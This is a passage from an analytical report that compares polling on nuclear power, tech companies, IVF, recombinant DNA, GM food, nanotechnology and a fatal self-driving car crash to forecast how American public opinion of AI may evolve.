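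People are still less keen on having a reactor nearby. In Gallup's March 2026 poll, 53% opposed a plant in their area. That is ten points lower than in 2001, but not far below the 56% that Harris found in 1978.

Energy prices are one possible reason for the recovery in support for nuclear power. Gallup suggests that low fuel prices reduced support in 2016 and that inflation since 2021 raised it again. But in the same poll, the share of Americans who worried a great deal about the availability and cost of energy fell from 47% in 2022 to 35% in 2025, while support was growing. High energy prices may have started the recovery, but they don't seem to have sustained it.

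Pew Research Center's *Americans' Shifting Views on Energy Issues* (2026) found that 54% of Republicans and 38% of Democrats wanted the government to encourage nuclear power, up from 42% and 32% in 2022. A conflict with Iran drove up fuel prices in March 2026, but that can't have caused the Democrats' increase, all of which had occurred by 2023.

Climate change probably matters more to some supporters of nuclear power than to others. In 2025, Pew Research Center asked people who favoured more plants to say why in their own words, and 40% mentioned clean or low-carbon energy. The climate argument persuaded some people even when nuclear power was at its least popular. Rosa reports that in March 1999, only 26% of Americans favoured building more plants, but 42% favoured nuclear power as a way to deal with the pollution that causes climate change. Yet climate concern probably doesn't explain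 why Republicans changed their minds. The share of Republicans who would put fossil fuels ahead of wind and solar power has doubled to 71% over the last six years, so they seem to want more energy of most conventional kinds. The two parties may well have reached the same view for different reasons, helped by politicians on both sides, who now back nuclear power.

The passing of time is the hardest explanation to test. If memories of past accidents had held support down, adults too young to remember them should be the most favourable. Consistent with this, 50% of adults under 35 in Gallup's 2026 poll would accept a nuclear plant in their area, compared with 39% of those aged 55 and over. But the younger group was no more likely to want greater emphasis on nuclear power (40% against 44%), and in Pew's 2025 survey, Republicans under 30 were 14 points less supportive of new plants than Republicans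 aged 65 and over. Time may have helped in another way, because American reactors ran for decades without a serious accident and people had little reason to think about them.

### The internet and technology companies

Technology companies were once among the best-liked institutions in the United States. Heimlich's *Macs Not Goldman Sachs* reports that in an early Pew poll, 68% of Americans said these companies had a positive effect on the country, almost the same share as for small businesses. The figure was 71% in 2015 but had fallen to 50% by 2019, while the negative share rose from 17% to 33%, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have become much less positive about tech companies' impact on the U.S.* Views worsened to a similar degree among members of both parties.

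After that, the parties diverged. Pew Research Center's *Anti-corporate sentiment in U.S. is now widespread in both parties* (2022) uses an online panel in which 58% of both Democrats and Republicans were positive in 2019. That is eight points above Pew's other figure for that year, so the two series can't be joined. By 2022, Democrats' views on the panel had not changed, but only 40% of Republicans were still positive. Overall, 49% of Americans were positive and 47% negative. The fall had been bipartisan for four years but became partisan within two or three more, so attitudes to AI may not stay similar in both parties.

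Gallup's yearly question about business sectors provides the longest series. According to Gallup, positive views of the internet industry averaged 46% between 2001 and 2005 and 52% between 2006 and 2014, then reached a record 60% in 2015. Views in the early years were less positive than people tend to remember, and took well over a decade to peak. The positive share then fell from 59% in 2017 to 45% in 2018 and 35% in 2021, and was 36% in 2024 (Gallup, 2024). Positive views of the computer industry fell from 75% in 2017 to 50% in 2022 but recovered to 59% by 2025, as Gallup's *Farming, Computer, Restaurant Industries Lead U.S. Ratings* reports.

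Between 2017 and 2024, the positive ratings of the internet and computer industries in Gallup's polling each fell by 23 points. About half of this decline may reflect a worse opinion of business in general, since the average positive rating of the 25 sectors Gallup asks about fell by 12 points, from 49% to 37%.

People kept using the products. In 2015, roughly a third of American adults still had no smartphone. In Echelon Insights' *April 2026 Consumer Omnibus Topline* (2026), 98% of respondents said someone in their household had one. Household figures are higher than personal ones, but clearly few people who came to think worse of technology companies gave up their phones. AI may be following the same course, as Americans' use of AI tools has risen quickly since 2024 without any rise in confidence.

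Use of a technology and approval of it can diverge, partly because people distinguish the technology from the companies behind it. YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026) asked Americans in February and March whether various technologies had been good or bad for society and for their own lives.

| Technology | Society: positive | Society: negative | Own life: positive | Own life: negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
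| Computers | 76% | 5% | 72% | 5% |
| The internet | 66% | 16% | 72% | 8% |
| Television | 57% | 15% | 55% | 9% |
| AI | 29% | 44% | 30% | 26% |
| Social media | 26% | 53% | 35% | 30% |

Two-thirds of Americans think the internet has been good for society, but little more than a third had a positive view of the internet industry in 2024. Much of the anger at the industry seems to be about its power. The Benton Institute's *Americans' Views of Technology Companies* reports that 78% said social media companies had too much power and influence in politics in February 2024, up from 72% in 2020. Gallup (2026) found that only 20% had high confidence in large technology companies in June 2026, while 39% had very little.

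People rate AI much closer to social media than to the internet. They are far less negative about how AI and social media affect their own lives than about how they affect society, so personal experience may do little to improve public opinion. Distrust also creates demand for regulation. In the YouGov survey, 67% wanted more regulation of technology companies and 4% wanted less.

### Bauer's comparison

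The social psychologist Martin Bauer has compared public resistance to nuclear power, computing and biotechnology. He likens resistance to pain, which signals that something needs attention and can lead to a change of course. On this view, a loss of public support helps shape a technology, and developers who respond to it can win support back. Bauer also writes that scientists tended to think the public was doubtful because people did not understand the science, while engineers were more inclined to think that people misjudged the risks.

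Neither explanation fully accounts for these cases. American opinion of technology companies fell while people became more familiar with their products, and Britons with close connections to science are more worried than others about its pace.

Public approval of a technology may also depend on whether people choose to use it. People bought computers for themselves and could see what they were getting, whereas utilities built nuclear reactors and the electricity was the same as before. That may be why nuclear power lost public approval and computing as such never did. Biotechnology is a mixed case, since many people who want new medicines are wary of genetically modified food. AI is also mixed, because people choose whether to use a chatbot but have no say in whether a company trains a more powerful model or an employer automates their job. The question of pace is mostly about those decisions.

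### How long popularity lasted

Three simple measures of whether enthusiasm lasted are how long after the peak it took for more than half of the public to answer negatively, how far support fell, and whether it returned.

| Series | Peak | Time to a negative majority | Depth of the fall | Did support return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building more nuclear plants, several pollsters | About 75% of those with a view, mid-1970s | About 10 years, on Rosa's dating | About 45 points by 1999 | Mostly, by 2025 |
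| Using nuclear energy, Gallup | 62% in 2010 | 6 years | At least 13 points | Yes, 61% in 2025 |
| Internet industry, Gallup | 60% in 2015 | Not reached (40% negative in 2024) | 25 points by 2021 | Not by 2024 |
| Computer industry, Gallup | 75% in 2017 | Not reached | 25 points by 2022 | Partly, 59% in 2025 |
| Technology companies, Pew | 71% in 2015 | Not reached by 2019 (33% negative) | 21 points by 2019 | No sign by 2022 on Pew's panel |

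Support took between four and ten years to fall in most of these series, and usually took longer to recover where it did. In Gallup's series, a majority opposed nuclear energy in 2016, and support took nine years to return to its old level. Support for new nuclear plants took several decades to recover.

The falls in the table are somewhat too large because they start from the highest reading in each series. Polls vary by chance, so an unusually high result will tend to be followed by a lower one even if nobody changes their mind. Positive views of the internet industry were 49% in 2014, 60% in 2015 and 53% in 2016, so the 2015 peak was probably partly due to chance. Comparing the average for 2013 to 2017 (55%) with the average for 2021 to 2024 (36%) gives a fall of 19 points, not 25. The same correction reduces the computer industry's fall from 25 points to 17. Both declines are still far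 too large to be explained by chance.

Selection bias is a more serious problem. Nuclear power and the internet companies are on this list because they lost support dramatically enough for people to study it. Pollsters mostly ask about technologies that are in dispute, so there are few polls on those that became popular and stayed popular. De Kirby and Nordhaus point out that pollsters almost stopped asking about nuclear power when the argument over it died down in the 1990s. Commentators once worried about television and computers too, but few Americans now think either has been bad for society. Early enthusiasm probably lasts more often than the cases in this section suggest.

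The list can also mislead in the opposite direction, because it leaves out technologies that lost so much support that companies abandoned them. A list like this can show how far support can fall and how long the fall can last, but it can't be used to estimate how likely a popular technology is to become unpopular.

Earlier technologies are a better guide to how long AI's unpopularity might last than to whether enthusiasm for it will fade. AI has been unpopular, or at best divisive, since the first regular polls in 2021, so it has no high level of support to lose. Its position is closer to that of nuclear power in the 1980s or social media now. It took decades, and new reasons to want nuclear power, before most Americans favoured building more plants. The internet industry's rating had hardly moved in the three years after its 2021 low, even though nearly everyone was using its products.

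## Does early alarm about a technology last?

People were more concerned than excited about AI when it came into mass use, so technologies that the public viewed with suspicion from the start may be closer precedents than nuclear power or the internet. In vitro fertilisation (IVF) won broad approval as soon as the first baby was born, and alarm over recombinant DNA mostly faded within about a decade. Europeans' hostility to genetically modified food lasted much longer. Nanotechnology is an exception, because the public alarm that experts expected never came.

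### In vitro fertilisation

In IVF, doctors fertilise an egg outside the body and transfer the embryo to the womb. Americans seem to have disliked IVF while it was still only an idea. Reason's *From Yuck to Yippee* cites a 1969 Harris poll in which a majority believed that producing test-tube babies was "against God's will". In the 1970s, the federal government suspended funding for IVF research and Congress considered outlawing the procedure.

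The first IVF baby, Louise Brown, was born in England in July 1978. Gallup and Harris both polled Americans within two weeks, and the Ethics Advisory Board's *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979) reprints the results. Gallup found 60% in favour and 27% against. Harris interviewed 1,501 women, of whom 52% approved and 24% disapproved. Among people who took a side, support was 69% in the Gallup poll and 68% in the Harris poll, so the result doesn't seem to depend much on how the pollster asked.

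It is less clear that the birth changed many minds. In *Pandora's Baby*, a review of Robin Marantz Henig's history of IVF, Weber calls the 1969 and 1978 surveys the same poll and describes a drastic shift between them. But Harris carried out the first and Gallup the second, and by Weber's account the earlier finding also covered artificial insemination and surrogate motherhood. Someone can also think a practice is against God's will without wanting to deny it to others. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Happy Birthday Louise* argues that the famous turnaround is rewritten history and that the public approved from the beginning. Both sides have a stake, because people who favour cloning or "designer babies" often say that the public will get used to them, as it did to IVF. These polls can't settle the matter because none of them included the 1978 question before the birth.

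The reasons for approval are better documented. Among the women who approved, 61% told Harris that IVF helps people who want children. Women who had struggled to conceive because of a problem of their own were only modestly more likely to approve than women overall (61% compared with 52%). For most supporters, it was enough to see the benefit to somebody else, and newspapers made that benefit easy to see. *‘Now She’s Just an Ordinary Baby’*, a study of the British press, notes that reporters wrote about one couple's happiness instead of laboratory techniques.

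Gallup thought that understanding IVF was the main reason people favoured it, since 75% of those who could explain the procedure were in favour, compared with 53% of those who couldn't. However, younger and better-educated people were more likely both to understand IVF and to approve of it, so understanding may not have been the cause.

Many of IVF's supporters also wanted it to go more slowly. In the Harris poll, 85% of women thought it should be available to married couples who could not otherwise have children, but 63% would have prohibited its use until further tests had shown its effect on birth defects, so at least 48% held both views. This is close to what many Americans now seem to want from AI. With IVF, doctors could gather the evidence people wanted by examining the babies. According to *A Baby Named Louise*, Louise Brown underwent more than 60 tests in her first days, and she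 later wrote that it was hard to tell what would have happened to IVF if she had been born with a disability.

Support for IVF kept growing after that, though it was already high. In Australia, approval of IVF for infertile married couples rose from 77% in 1981 to 86% in 2001, according to *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology*. Gallup's *Americans Back IVF; Divide on Morality of Destroying Embryos* reports that in May 2024, 82% of Americans considered IVF morally acceptable and 10% considered it wrong.

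One objection to IVF, that it involves destroying embryos, seems to have hardly faded. In a 1978 Harris poll of women, 45% would have let doctors discard spare embryos and 40% would not. In 2024, 49% of Americans thought that destroying frozen embryos was moral and 43% disagreed. The questions and samples differ, so the comparison is rough. The birth of healthy babies was good evidence that IVF was safe, but it had no bearing on the moral status of an embryo.

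### Recombinant DNA

Scientists themselves raised the alarm about recombinant DNA, which is genetic material made by joining genes from different species. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* traces the alarm to a worry about the biochemist Paul Berg's work with genes from a tumour virus. If those genes got into *E. coli*, a bacterium that biologists grow in laboratories and that also lives in the human gut, they might endanger laboratory staff.

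In July 1974, Berg and other leading biologists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to pause such experiments, and researchers did. About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. Most agreed to resume under strict rules, which the National Institutes of Health issued in July 1976. The rules matched each kind of experiment to a level of physical containment, from ordinary good practice up to airlocks and protective clothing. Riskier experiments also required weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million was expected to survive outside the laboratory.

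The wider public became alarmed about recombinant DNA research later than scientists did. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976), from an activist group of scientists, describes two overflowing hearings that summer in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard University planned a special laboratory for the research. The city council halted the riskier experiments for some months, then allowed them in 1977 under its own safety rules. Congress passed none of the legal controls proposed in the 1970s, but Cambridge's rules are an exception to the National Library of Medicine's statement that none became law.

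Accounts differ on whether the scientists' caution calmed the public. The National Library of Medicine gives it much of the credit. Science for the People's *Dealing With Experts* argues that the call for a pause spread the news far beyond science, and that visible disagreement among experts then added to popular doubt. Both could be right, since the pause may have alarmed people in 1974 and the rules may have reassured them a few years later, once researchers had worked under those rules without an accident.

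By 1986 few Americans wanted genetic engineering research to stop. The Office of Technology Assessment's *New Developments in Biotechnology* (1987), written for Congress, reports a Harris survey of 1,273 adults from that autumn, in which 82% wanted the research to continue and 66% thought genetic engineering would make life better. We can't say how far opinion had moved, because the main evidence of the earlier alarm is hearings and proposed laws, not polls. Experience of the benefits can't explain much of this support either, since only a few products had reached the market.

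The fear had not gone away. In the same survey, 52% thought genetically engineered products were at least somewhat likely to be a serious danger to people or the environment. Yet 73% of those who thought a serious danger likely still wanted the research to go on. The wish to stop the research had faded, or perhaps had never been widespread. Support also depended on scale, with 82% favouring small experimental releases of altered organisms but only 42% willing to let companies use them on a large scale.

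Another result is relevant to AI. When Harris described an altered organism that would greatly increase farm production, 55% would approve its use if the risk of losing some local species were 1 in 1,000, but only 46% would if the risk were "unknown, but very remote". Many people apparently prefer a measured risk, even a fairly high one, to a lower risk that nobody has measured.

### Genetically modified food

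Genetically modified (GM) crops came from the same technique, and in Europe they met far more resistance. The best evidence is the Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey, which covered biotechnology seven times between 1991 and 2010. The last of these, reported in the European Commission's *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010* (2010), had 30,800 respondents in 32 countries.

Support for GM food fell in the late 1990s and did not recover. GMWatch's *Biotech industry loses GM plot* (2006) cites Eurobarometer figures showing that support in Germany fell from 56% in 1996 to 30% in the survey published ten years later. GMWatch campaigns against GM crops and had reason to pick a striking example, but it adds that support in many other EU countries had also dropped below its 1996 level. Politicians responded to the public mood. The EU never passed a ban, but governments blocked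 or withheld approvals, creating a de facto moratorium on new GM crops from late 1998 until 2004.

Europeans objected to some uses of biotechnology but not others. In *Agricultural Biotech And Public Attitudes In The EU*, the social psychologist George Gaskell, who led much of the Eurobarometer analysis, compares opinions of seven applications. Genetic tests and medicines did well, while crops, cloned animals and food did badly. The less useful people thought an application was, the riskier and less morally acceptable they found it, and the less they supported it. Gaskell calls usefulness a precondition for support and the "Achilles heel" of the first GM foods. Most early GM crops resisted insects or weedkillers, which helped farmers. Shoppers saw food that was no tastier or healthier than before, so even a small risk must have seemed pointless.

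The problem with this explanation is that people who dislike a product for some other reason may also call it useless, and the ratings alone can't show which came first. But the difference between medicine and food persisted. Pincock reports in *More Europeans back biotech* that support for medical and industrial biotechnology surged between 2002 and the 2005 Eurobarometer, while opposition to GM farming remained widespread in all but a few countries.

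Low trust in regulators was the other main cause. Nanowerk's *Europeans and biotechnologies in 2010* (2010) summarises the Commission's view that Europe had a crisis of confidence in technology and regulation in the 1990s, after failures over BSE ("mad cow disease") and contaminated blood. So GM food arrived when many Europeans had stopped believing official assurances about food safety.

By 2010 that crisis had largely passed, but attitudes to GM food had not recovered. GMWatch's *Eurobarometer* reports that strong support was down to 5%, and that support in Spain, where farmers grow GM maize commercially, had fallen by 20% in five years. It seems that distrust can turn people against a technology and that restoring trust doesn't necessarily win them back.

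Americans took GM food more calmly at first. The United States imposed no moratorium, and in 2000 only 21% of Americans thought modifying crops' genes was extremely or very dangerous to the environment, according to the National Science Foundation. By 2018 that share had risen to 39%, slightly below its 2016 level. Pew Research Center found that concern about health rose too, with nearly half of Americans in 2018 thinking GM ingredients made food less healthy, up from 39% two years earlier. Pew's *Public and Scientists' Views on Science and Society* (2015) found that only 37% of the public thought GM food generally safe to eat, compared with 88% of the members of a large American scientific society.

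Worry about GM food grew over some two decades, even though a 2016 National Academies report found no evidence that GM crops had caused substantial harm to health or the environment over that period. A good safety record doesn't reassure people who never hear about it, and 71% of Americans in Pew's 2018 survey had heard little or nothing about GM food. This lack of awareness probably also kept them from turning their worry into a political demand.

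### Nanotechnology

Nanotechnology, the making of materials and devices at a scale of billionths of a metre, never caused a public outcry, though the conditions for one seemed to be in place in the early 2000s. Investors and governments were making large promises, the computer scientist Bill Joy had warned of catastrophe, and Michael Crichton had written a frightening novel about the technology. *Anticipating public reactions to emerging sciences and technologies*, a post on the science and society blog Making Science Public, recalls that academics feared another dispute like the one over GM food. The post leaves open whether the public stayed calm because of the many efforts to involve them, such as citizen panels, or despite those efforts.

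A simpler explanation for the lack of alarm is that most people hadn't heard of these technologies. In 2010, only 45% of Europeans had heard of nanotechnology, according to Nanowerk. EPWS's *Europeans support responsible innovation in life sciences and biotechnology* reports that 83% had never heard of synthetic biology, the design of new biological parts and organisms. Lack of alarm doesn't imply approval, and the share of Europeans who expected nanotechnology to make things worse had risen by 2010.

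AI can't follow this course. In 2018, four years before ChatGPT was released, Making Science Public described awareness of AI as already quite high and said that enthusiasts and alarmists were forming opposite camps.

### What separates fading alarm from lasting alarm

Five conditions seem to explain most of the differences. The entries in the table are rough judgements.

| Condition | IVF | Recombinant DNA research | GM food in Europe | Nanotechnology |
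|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible benefit | A child for a childless couple | Mostly promised | Little for shoppers | Little that people noticed |
| Ability to opt out | Complete | Good, except near laboratories | Poor without clear labels | Poor, but few people knew |
| Trust in regulators | No major failure | Mixed | Low after food scandals | Hardly tested |
| Organised opposition | Mainly religious | Some scientists and local groups | Strong environmental groups | Weak |
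| Moral objection | Lasting, over embryos | A minority | Widespread | Little sign of it |
| What happened to alarm | Faded quickly | Mostly faded | Lasted | Never spread |

Four cases are too few to show how much each condition matters, especially as the unfavourable ones occurred together in the case of GM food. A narrower comparison is more informative. Europeans accepted medicines but not foods made with the same technique, in the same years and under largely the same governments. This suggests that benefit matters a great deal, although patients can also refuse a medicine more easily than shoppers can avoid an ingredient.

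The second comparison is between Europeans and Americans, who were offered much the same GM food with equally little benefit to shoppers. Americans reacted more mildly, so the lack of benefit can't fully explain European opposition. General distrust of government can't fully explain it either, because in 1986 most Americans were already inclined to believe environmental groups over federal agencies when the two disagreed about risks. The difference may be that European regulators had recently failed on food safety, which gave campaigners a widely known example.

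Moral objection seems to last longest. When Gallup first asked about cloning in 2001, 88% of Americans considered human cloning morally wrong. In May 2026, 86% did, and the share never fell below 81% in between. Animal cloning has not gained acceptance either, with 31% finding it acceptable in 2001 and 27% in 2026. The latest figure is a record low, but Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* shows that acceptance of birth control and gambling fell in the same year, so the drop may have little to do with cloning. Moral objections to IVF over embryos are similar. Evidence that a technology is safe doesn't resolve objections made on other grounds.

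### How AI compares

AI has a visible benefit, and most Americans have now used it, but fewer than a third say it has been good for their own lives. That is a better record than early GM food had, but far short of IVF's. Medical uses may do the most to improve public opinion of AI, since most people see curing diseases as a good reason to develop expert-level AI. Louise Brown's health reassured people about IVF because they had feared birth defects, and her health was direct evidence on that question. A cure developed with AI would not reassure people in the same way, because it would not be evidence about job losses or about whether people can control AI systems.

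People can only partly opt out of AI, and the widespread expectation of job losses suggests that many feel exposed to it whether or not they use it. In this respect AI is more like unlabelled GM food than like IVF, which affected almost nobody who didn't choose it.

Trust in national institutions and large technology companies is also low. Neither is the same as trust in AI regulators, and the United States has not had a regulatory failure over AI as well known as BSE was in Europe. But a government trying to reassure people after such a failure would start with little public trust.

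Organised groups such as the Future of Life Institute oppose the pace of AI development, and by September 2026 leaders of AI companies were also calling for a slowdown. The biologists who gave a similar warning in 1974 stopped the experiments they were worried about, wrote rules and then resumed, whereas AI companies have kept releasing stronger systems. The AI leaders' warnings may therefore increase alarm, as the biologists' letter did, without the visible restraint that seems to have reduced it afterwards.

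Of the reasons alarm about a technology lasts, moral objection seems the least likely to apply to AI. Most opposition to AI seems conditional, since few voters chose a temporary ban when the AI Policy Institute offered mandatory safety measures as an alternative. If voters thought building powerful AI was wrong in itself, as most Americans think human cloning is, many more would presumably have chosen the ban. But pollsters have asked more about AI's risks than about whether it is wrong, and moral objection could still grow, for instance to machines that imitate people.

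On these five conditions, AI is closer to GM food than to IVF. It seems most likely that people will stay uneasy about AI, but that their wish to stop its development will be weaker than their unease and more likely to change. Americans felt much the same way about genetic engineering in 1986.

### Where AI fits no precedent

AI keeps changing in a way that the other technologies did not. Doctors repeated much the same IVF procedure, so every healthy child was evidence that the next would be healthy. Biologists relaxed their rules as they gained experience with the bacteria they had worried about. AI companies replace their systems every few months with more capable ones, so a good record with one model is weaker evidence about its successor. Years of safe chatbots are hardly reassuring to someone whose main fear is an AI more capable than any human. Nobody can measure that risk, either,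 and in 1986 risks of this kind put people off even when they heard that the risk was very remote.

AI is also the only one of these technologies that most people have knowingly used while most people worry about it. Few Americans ever needed IVF, hardly anyone handled recombinant DNA, and shoppers mostly ate GM ingredients without noticing. People's own experience will therefore shape their opinion of AI more than it shaped their opinion of the others. That experience can improve their opinion or worsen it, since someone who saves an hour a day with a chatbot may also lose their job to the model behind it.

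## How much do accidents and sudden events move opinion, and for how long?

Opinion on nuclear power and GM food changed over decades, but an accident can move polls within weeks. AI had alarming events in 2026. Whether such events add to support for slowing AI depends on how far they move opinion and, more importantly for a forecast, how much of that change lasts a year. The evidence is patchy because pollsters have rarely asked the right question just before a disaster. Where they did, the jump was often around ten points. A year later, nearly all of the change remained in some cases and none in others.

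### Four accounts of what a shock does

The economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in his 1972 essay *Up and Down with Ecology*. It has five stages:

1. A problem exists and experts worry about it, but the public pays little attention.
2. A dramatic event alarms people, who are also confident that society can solve the problem quickly.
3. People learn what a solution would cost, including what they would have to give up themselves.
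4. Interest declines as some people lose heart, others get bored and a new issue arrives.
5. Attention settles at a low level, though a higher one than before the alarm, and the laws and agencies created in the second stage live on.

Downs expected this pattern for problems that hurt only a minority, that come from arrangements benefiting many people, and that are not exciting enough to stay in the news. AI meets the second condition but does not clearly meet the others, because most Americans expect it to eliminate jobs and companies make news by releasing a new model every few months. Attention to AI may therefore decline more slowly than in the pattern Downs described.

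The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied how sudden events affect governments. In *After Disaster* (1997), he defined a focusing event as a sudden, rare event that does harm or suggests worse harm to come, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to the public and officials at almost the same time. Because officials have no head start, they can't easily keep the issue off the agenda. Groups that already wanted a change then use the event as proof that they were right. Birkland found that an event's political effect depends heavily on whether such groups exist, which is one reason a terrible event can change very little.

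Some harmless events also have enormous effects. The geographer Roger Kasperson and colleagues tried to explain this in *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988). In their account, an event signals how dangerous something is, and scientists, journalists, campaigners and officials strengthen or weaken that signal as they pass it on. People respond to the version that reaches them, and their responses have further effects, such as lost sales, lawsuits and new rules, which become news in turn. The reaction depends less on the number of victims than on what the event seems to reveal. People may learn nothing new about trains from a crash that kills dozens, but a small accident with an unfamiliar technology may make them suspect that nobody understands it.

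In 1981 the sociologist Allan Mazur argued that opposition to a disputed technology rises and falls with the amount of news coverage, even if the reporting is balanced, because readers who see experts disagreeing about a danger tend to be cautious. His is the simplest of the four accounts and the easiest to test, because it predicts which way opinion will move and that it will move back. But a frightening event could increase both coverage and opposition, which weakens his evidence that coverage is the cause.

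### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The accident released little radiation, but well over 100,000 people left their homes. In CBS News polls, approval of building more nuclear plants fell from 69% in July 1977 to 46% in April 1979.

The accident can't have caused all of this 23-point fall, because support was already declining. Among people who took a side, approval fell from about 77% to 53% in the CBS polls. In the Harris poll of October 1978, five months before the accident, it was about 67%. Comparing different pollsters' results is imprecise, but it suggests that about ten points of the fall came before the accident and that the accident caused about 14 at most. Mazur found that opposition then declined within a couple of months, as coverage fell.

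The explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in April 1986 was far worse, and spread radioactive material across much of Europe. In the CBS series, American approval of new plants was 34% soon afterwards, 12 points lower than after Three Mile Island. The two polls were seven years apart, so again the accident explains only part of the fall. The psychologist Bas Verplanken used a better design in the Netherlands, questioning the same people before and after Chernobyl. They became more hostile to nuclear power after the accident, and later moved part of the way back.

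British support for nuclear power seems to have recovered less after Chernobyl. The psychologist Wouter Poortinga told PoliticsHome that the accident "led to long term opposition to nuclear power" in the 1980s. He and his colleagues wrongly expected the next nuclear disaster to have the same effect.

### Fukushima

The next disaster began on 11 March 2011, when a tsunami struck the Fukushima nuclear power plant in Japan. *Acceptance of nuclear power* (Siegrist and Visschers, 2013) followed 463 people in German-speaking Switzerland through three postal surveys, conducted in autumn 2010, immediately after the accident and half a year later. Acceptance of nuclear power fell. Because the same people answered each time, a change in who took part can't explain the fall, as it might when a pollster draws a fresh sample for each survey.

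Some of these changes lasted well beyond the first months. Siegrist, Sütterlin and Keller (2014), in *Why have some people changed their attitudes toward nuclear power*, used a telephone panel interviewed about 15 months before the accident and about 20 months after it to investigate why some former supporters had become opponents or undecided. *Risk Perception of Nuclear Energy After Fukushima*, a study of Swiss opinion and media, found that attention to the drawbacks of nuclear energy remained high while coverage of its benefits returned to roughly its earlier level. This fits Kasperson's account rather better than Mazur's, which concerns only the amount of coverage. The study also notes that trust strongly affected how risky and how useful the Swiss thought nuclear power was, both before and just after the accident.

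After the Fukushima accident, support for nuclear power fell in Japan, Switzerland, Belgium and Italy, but hardly changed in Britain. Poortinga and his colleagues compared national surveys in Britain and Japan from before and after the accident. He told PoliticsHome that British opinion may have held steady because people blamed the accident on an earthquake and a tsunami, which they did not expect at home. He also described British support as "reluctant acceptance", so enthusiasm doesn't explain why it lasted. *Public opinion change after the Fukushima nuclear accident* used a survey of more than 23,000 people in 41 countries to test the effects of distance from Japan, press freedom, and existing and planned nuclear plants. It concludes that earlier research had misunderstood how national context affects opinion, so simple rules about which countries will react are probably unreliable.

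In China, researchers surveyed an area near a nuclear plant around the time of the accident and again three years later. *The changing risk perception towards nuclear power in China* reports that acceptance recovered greatly among the people for whom it had dropped most sharply. Some of that recovery may be a statistical effect, since any group selected for an extreme reading is likely to look less extreme the next time. But people were still more opposed to a plant in their own city than before the accident, and much less willing to tolerate incidents. This suggests that people can return to supporting a technology in general while remaining quicker to turn against it.

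American support for nuclear energy had apparently recovered from Fukushima within a year. Gallup found 57% in favour a few days before the tsunami and 57% again a year later. Yet CBS News found a drop right after the accident, with 43% approving of new plants, compared with 57% in 2008. If the whole 14-point drop was a temporary reaction, it must have had a half-life of about six months or less. A six-month half-life would have left 3.5 points after a year, too small a change for Gallup's sample to detect reliably. This is only a rough bound because the two polls asked different questions, but the example shows how an annual poll can miss a short shock completely.

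### A worked example: the fatal Uber crash

In March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The American Automobile Association (AAA), a motoring organisation, had been asking drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (Korosec, 2018) reports that the share who were afraid had fallen from 78% in early 2017 to 63% that December. In April 2018, about a month after the crash, it was 73%, according to *Self-driving car crashes put a dent in consumer trust, poll says* (Hawkins). The next survey, in January 2019, found 71%, which Insurance Journal's *Most Americans Continue to Be Very Afraid of Self-Driving Cars* calls "virtually unchanged". Ten months after the crash, eight points of the ten-point rise remained.

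Fear rose most among young drivers. AAA reported an increase from 49% to 64% among millennials, who had been the least worried generation and so had the most room for an increase.

One can describe such a jump with a simple equation:

opinion(t) = baseline + lasting shift + temporary shift × 2^(−t/h)

Here *t* is the number of months since the event and *h* is the half-life, the time it takes for half of the temporary shift to disappear. With a baseline of 63%, the two later readings give:

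- At 1 month: lasting shift + temporary shift × 2^(−1/h) = 10
- At 10 months: lasting shift + temporary shift × 2^(−10/h) = 8

These are two equations with three unknowns, so calculating the half-life requires an assumption about how much of the shift is permanent. If none of it is, the shift shrank from 10 points to 8 in nine months, so 2^(−9/h) = 0.8 and the half-life h is 9 ÷ log₂(1.25), or about 28 months. If 6 points are permanent, the temporary part shrank from 4 points to 2, so the half-life is nine months. The table adds a third possibility and projects all three forward.

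| Assumed lasting shift | Temporary shift at the start | Half-life | Fear after 2 years | Fear after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 10.3 points | 28 months | 68.7% | 65.3% |
| 6 points | 4.3 points | 9 months | 69.7% | 69.0% |
| 7.5 points | 3.0 points | 4 months | 70.5% | 70.5% |

All three fit the readings perfectly, and after two years they still differ by less than two points, too little for a survey of a thousand people to detect. The difference would be large enough to see only after about five years. The ten-point jump is clearly larger than sampling error would usually produce, but the fall from 73% to 71% is not, so there may have been no decline.

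A more basic problem is that the baseline is uncertain. Fear had fallen by 15 points during 2017 without any event of comparable size, so either the survey results vary a lot without such events or one of the readings was unusual. The 63% reading before the crash may have been unusually low, and fear might have risen again anyway. If the true level before the crash was nearer the average of the two 2017 readings, about 70%, the crash raised fear by only two or three points.

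Later surveys give some support to this. In early 2017, 19% of drivers would trust a self-driving car and 4% were unsure, according to Automotive Fleet's *Americans Remain Wary of Self-Driving Cars* (2017). In 2025, 13% would trust the car, 26% were unsure and 61% were afraid, according to KQAK's *AAA*. Among drivers who took a side, about 80% were afraid in early 2017 and 82% in 2025. This comparison is tentative, because AAA may have started offering "unsure" more openly. Still, drivers seem to have been about as wary before the crash as they were seven years after it, and the lower level of fear in December 2017 may have been the exception.

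### ChatGPT as a shock

The largest jump in American opinion of AI followed the release of ChatGPT rather than an accident. Pew Research Center recorded a 14-point rise in concern in the months after the release, and the national figure showed no sign of falling over the next three years.

Unlike Fukushima, ChatGPT's release was not a sudden shock to public opinion. Pew surveyed people in December 2022, about two weeks after the launch, and found almost the same level of concern as a year earlier. Concern rose over the following months, as people tried the chatbot, read about it and heard prominent researchers call for a pause. The polls can't separate the effect of the product from the effect of the argument about it. Kasperson's account fits well, since the release itself harmed nobody and many people passed on the signal of risk.

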